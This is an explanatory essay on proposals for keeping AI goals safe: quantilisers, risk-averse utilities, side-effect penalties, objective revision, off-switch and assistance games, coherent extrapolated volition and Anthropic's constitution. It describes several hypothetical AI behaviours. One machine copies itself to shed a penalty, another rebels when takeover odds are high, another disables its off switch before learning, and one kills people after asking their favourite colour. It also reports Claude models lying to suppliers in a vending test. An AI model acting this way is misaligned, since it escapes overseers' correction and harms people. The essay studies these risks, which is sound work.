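A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility passes a threshold. If someone asks it for ten paperclips, it can buy a box and stop, unlike a machine that maximises its certainty of having ten. But seizing a steelworks would also pass the threshold, and so would building a maximiser. One critic imagines an AI with an objective that penalises effort, so it doesn't build a fortress around its paperclips. Instead, it rents a server and runs a copy of itself without that penalty.

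Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful version called a quantiliser. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts with a range of possible actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top tenth, or some other fraction.

Suppose one person in a million, given a paperclip factory to run, would try to seize the world's steel, and this plan has the highest expected number of paperclips. A maximiser would always choose it. A quantiliser that keeps the top tenth would choose it one time in 100,000, because discarding nine-tenths of the probability makes each remaining action ten times as likely. The same reasoning limits the expected harm:

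expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ expected harm from the person / q

Here q is the fraction kept. A quantiliser that keeps only the top hundredth will usually find better plans, but it could do up to a hundred times as much expected harm as the person.

Having the machine pick at random among good plans could make the paperclip disaster very unlikely. It wouldn't prevent the uninhabited world, because a company that did this would lose business to one whose machine took the best plan.

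Even for a single machine, the protection depends on the starting range of actions. If that range came from the habits of AI engineers, building a maximiser might not look unusual. The limit also weakens with repetition. Ten choices in a row, each from the top tenth, can make a particular ten-step plan 10¹⁰ times as likely, so the machine could have a 1% chance of following a plan that a person would follow with probability one in 10¹². *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that designers would need some way to choose an acceptable level of risk. The research organisation Forethought regards how to train a quantiliser as an open problem.

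### Enough of each thing

A living body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within certain ranges, and too much of any of them is as dangerous as too little. A machine could have several goals of this kind, each with a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the target, so it would be penalised for making too many paperclips. Missing one target by 4 would give a penalty of 16, while missing two targets by 2 each would give a total of only 8, so the machine would do better to keep its goals in balance.

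For goods that people always want more of, designers could use diminishing returns. Forethought proposes giving AIs utility functions of this sort, which make them averse to risk. The effect can be large. Take the earlier machine that expects a trillion paperclips from obedience and 10³⁰ from a successful takeover. If it simply counts paperclips, it will rebel when its chance of success exceeds one in 10¹⁸. Suppose its utility is instead the logarithm of the number:

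U = log₁₀(paperclips)

Obedience is now worth 12 and a successful takeover 30. If a failed takeover leaves a single paperclip, failure is worth 0, so the machine will rebel only if it thinks its chance of success exceeds 12/30, or 40%. That protects people only while they can resist well enough to keep its estimate from rising above 40%.

The list of goals also has to be right. A machine that balanced steel, electricity and paperclips would have no reason to spare anyone, and one whose list left out consciousness could still produce an uninhabited world. Competition could also produce one, since a market has no upper target for profit. Even a system given several goals may not balance them. Pihlakas and co-authors found that small language models drifted into maximising one quantity.

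### Leaving everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a machine that must not change the level of anything its objective leaves out. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, because nothing else that people value has changed.

Their website example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and variety and well-being at 6, which uses 74 of the 100 available units. The machine can use the other 26 to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, and the total rises from 14 to about 19.5. If variety and well-being start at 7 instead, all the units are already in use and the machine can do nothing, even though people would gain from trading some variety for more revenue.

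Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested a penalty based on how far the world differs from the way it would probably have been without the machine. Turning the Earth into paperclip factories would lead to an enormous penalty. Curing malaria might too, since millions of people would be alive who would otherwise have died. Designers could exempt good changes, but then they would need the list of human values that the penalty was supposed to replace.

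A strict rule against side effects might stop a single machine from removing consciousness, but it would not stop Bostrom's uploads from outsourcing their own minds. Owners who switched the rule off would also have an advantage over competitors who kept it.

### Changing the objective along the way

The website's designers were right to ask for more revenue and engagement at first, but they kept asking for too long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can do better by revising an incomplete objective as conditions change.

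The theorem uses a quantity they call sensitivity, which is roughly how much people gain from a little more of something, divided by the resources it takes:

sensitivity of an item = (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

Here s is the amount of the item, U is what people value and C measures the use of resources. On the website, the sensitivity is 1/(2s). When revenue is 1 and variety is 7, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for variety, so revenue is the better thing to ask for.

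Suppose the objective covers the items with the highest sensitivities and values them as people do. By the theorem, any change that raises the objective also raises what people value, provided the new state is close enough to the current one. People can then check the new state, choose a new objective and repeat the process. On the website, all four sensitivities become equal when every item reaches 5. The designers should switch the machine off there because that is the best possible state.

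The guarantee has several conditions. People must know which items currently matter most to them, and each extra unit of an item must not be worth more to them than the last. The machine must not waste anything, so it may reduce variety only as much as a gain in revenue or engagement requires. Without this condition, it could destroy much of the variety for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. It must also move slowly enough for people to revise the objective before it leaves the region where the theorem applies. If the designers came back only after the site had passed 7, 7, 1, 1, they would be worse off than when they started.

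The theorem guarantees improvement but not the best result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can reach the best result by revising the objective under the rule against side effects. At each step, people name only the most and least sensitive items, and the machine holds everything else fixed.

Regular revision could stop a paperclip machine early if the machine let people change its goal, but a maximiser has strong reason not to let them. In the uninhabited world, people could revise their own machines' objectives, but nobody can change what competition rewards.

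### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell proposes giving the machine a reason to accept correction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out his three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which the person and the machine share one utility function but only the person knows it.

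*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to approve it or switch the machine off. Suppose the machine assigns a 70% probability to the plan being worth 10 to her and a 30% probability to its being worth −20 to her. Switching off is worth 0.

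act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

propose and wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better because she will stop the plan if it is bad. If she always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the machine is.

But she may make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting as long as e is below about 46%. A machine that was 99% sure of the same plan would wait only if she made mistakes less than about 2% of the time. Sometimes a machine shouldn't wait for a person's decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

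In principle, an assistance game would prevent the paperclip disaster, since the machine would treat people's horror at the plan as a reason to drop it. It wouldn't prevent the uninhabited world. Bostrom's uploads hire executive modules to examine the uploads' goals and manage their affairs accordingly, which is much the same help that an assistance game is supposed to provide.

The main objection, described in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that the machine can instead prevent people from switching it off, learn everything it can about what they want, and then act on its conclusions. Once it expects to learn nothing more from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recognised part of this problem. Their result assumes the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. With other sources, the machine might disable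 the switch first and learn afterwards.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine that concludes that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. When they rush to switch it off, it asks what the colour is, and after they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

Russell replied that a machine could become certain of something so wrong only if its starting assumptions had ruled out the truth. He added that a machine with slightly wrong values might still give people 99.9% of what a perfect one would, far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to state would give the machine values so far from human ones that acting on them would destroy everything people care about. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question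 in the dispute is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

Marklund and colleagues' result about means and ends supports Yudkowsky's worry, because a common way of learning from choices went wrong even with unlimited data. Defenders of assistance games can point out that a machine with a billion years ahead could spend a thousand of them, only one-millionth of its time, checking its conclusions, but checking helps only if the right answer is among those the machine considers.

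*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values can't be measured against each other, the "true utility function" that a machine tries to learn doesn't exist. Such values also weaken the machine's reason to defer because, as Benavoli and colleagues show, someone forced to choose between two options she can't compare may choose differently on different days, and so look irrational to the machine. They propose giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it and shutdown doesn't depend on the machine's uncertainty alone.

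### Working out what people would want on reflection

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge possible outcomes if they were more intelligent, had better memories and had thought about the outcomes for a very long time. This is indirect specification, in which designers describe how to find the goal instead of stating it.

In 2004, Yudkowsky developed a version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agreed. For example, someone who asks for the left-hand box because she thinks it contains a diamond would ask for the right-hand box if she knew the diamond was in that one.

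Asking a machine to do what people would want after long reflection could prevent both disasters. Few people would then choose paperclips or an unconscious world, and a machine powerful enough to carry out their wishes might also be able to restrain competition. The machine could reject Bostrom's false utopia too, even if people would approve of it today.

Nobody knows how to turn coherent extrapolated volition into a program. According to Arbital, it doesn't look like something anyone could write as a simple function of what the machine observes. Designers would have to decide whose wishes count and what sort of reflection improves those wishes. People who started with different values, or met the same arguments in a different order, might never agree. A mistake here could leave a very powerful machine with a bad goal and no reason to reconsider it.

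Russell doesn't accept that this merely moves the problem elsewhere. He argues that someone who has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress by writing down a method that works, even before doing the calculation. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but he doesn't think anyone has found one.

### Describing a good character

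AI companies already use a more modest form of indirect specification, in which they describe in ordinary language how a model should behave and train it on the description. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that describes the character the company wants it to have and explains why. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers.

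The constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules, partly because training Claude on a narrow rule might teach it the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. The constitution does include a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons that could kill huge numbers of people.

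It also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgement. If training succeeded, this would avoid the problem of fully updated deference, because Claude's willingness to accept correction would not disappear as it learned more.

Training doesn't always succeed. The constitution says that Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, even to be polite. Yet several Claude models released since then lied to suppliers in the vending machine test, although Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud. These results don't show how much the constitution helped, because no test included an otherwise identical model trained without it.

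A machine that really had the character Anthropic describes would not turn the world into paperclips. But it could not by itself prevent an uninhabited world if less scrupulous machines were more profitable. Vending-Bench gives some hope, because one of the most honest models also earned one of the highest balances.

### Taxing the outsourcers

Avoiding the uninhabited world requires changing what competition rewards. Bostrom first considers preventing agents that care only about efficiency from appearing. Software can check that every copy of a mind is identical to the original, but minds also change as they learn and grow, or when someone combines modules in a new way. Stopping all these changes might require a society to ban experiments. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure and copy themselves if they could, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove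 them.

He therefore proposes changing the conditions under which different kinds of agents succeed. A ban on outsourcing mental work would often rule out the most efficient way to get things done. A tax would discourage outsourcing where it brings little benefit, and the revenue could subsidise eudaemonic agents. Many unfeeling machines would be harmless or useful, so there would be no need to eliminate them.

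Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 2% a year and their rivals' by 3%, and that the two groups start out equally rich. A tax of one-sixth of the rivals' income would cut their growth to 2.5%. If the government gave the money to the eudaemonic agents, their wealth would also grow by 2.5%, and each group would keep half of the total.

One country could not do this alone for long. Its economy would now grow by 2.5% a year, while an equally rich country where everyone reinvested everything would grow by 3%. After about 944 years, the first country would have 1% of their combined wealth. It would have stopped selection within its borders, but selection between countries would continue. A government that foresaw this might abandon the policy well before the country fell behind.

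Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. The singleton might be a government, an alliance, a machine or even a moral code that almost everyone followed and enforced. It could leave most of life alone and step in only when something threatened its basic laws. Before it settled other planets, it would need to make sure the settlers and their descendants would keep those laws.

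His argument assumes a country that falls far enough behind can't protect itself. If defence were much easier than attack, as Assadi suggests it might be, the country could keep its territory and its way of life with only 1% of the wealth. It would still lose the chance to settle the rest of space, which Bostrom counts as a disaster in itself.

### One power or many

A singleton might save the world from competition, but a paperclip maximiser that had defeated its rivals would also be a singleton. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom warned that the first superintelligence might be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and block any attempt to stop it. A year later, he listed an overwhelmingly powerful machine among the possible ways to keep the world inhabited, but he specified that it would be benevolent.

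The remedies for the two disasters therefore conflict. Quantilisers, penalties for side effects and off switches limit how far a machine pursues its goal or make it easier to stop. A singleton that protects eudaemonic agents has to be strong enough to prevent rivals from appearing and stable enough to resist being overturned, perhaps for millions of years. If people could easily change its goals, some future majority or faction might abolish that protection, but if they couldn't, any mistake in the original goals might be permanent.

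A human singleton could also go wrong. Bostrom warns that creating one might increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, and he leaves open whether people should work towards one now. Out of a similar fear, Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, much as soldiers or officials might refuse an order. This wouldn't rule out a world government formed by consent, but it would rule out the quickest ways to create a singleton.

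Waiting has risks too. If uploads could multiply within days, competition might transform the world before governments agreed on a treaty. But if the change took centuries, people could try weaker forms of cooperation and learn more about machines before giving one of them power that nobody could take back.
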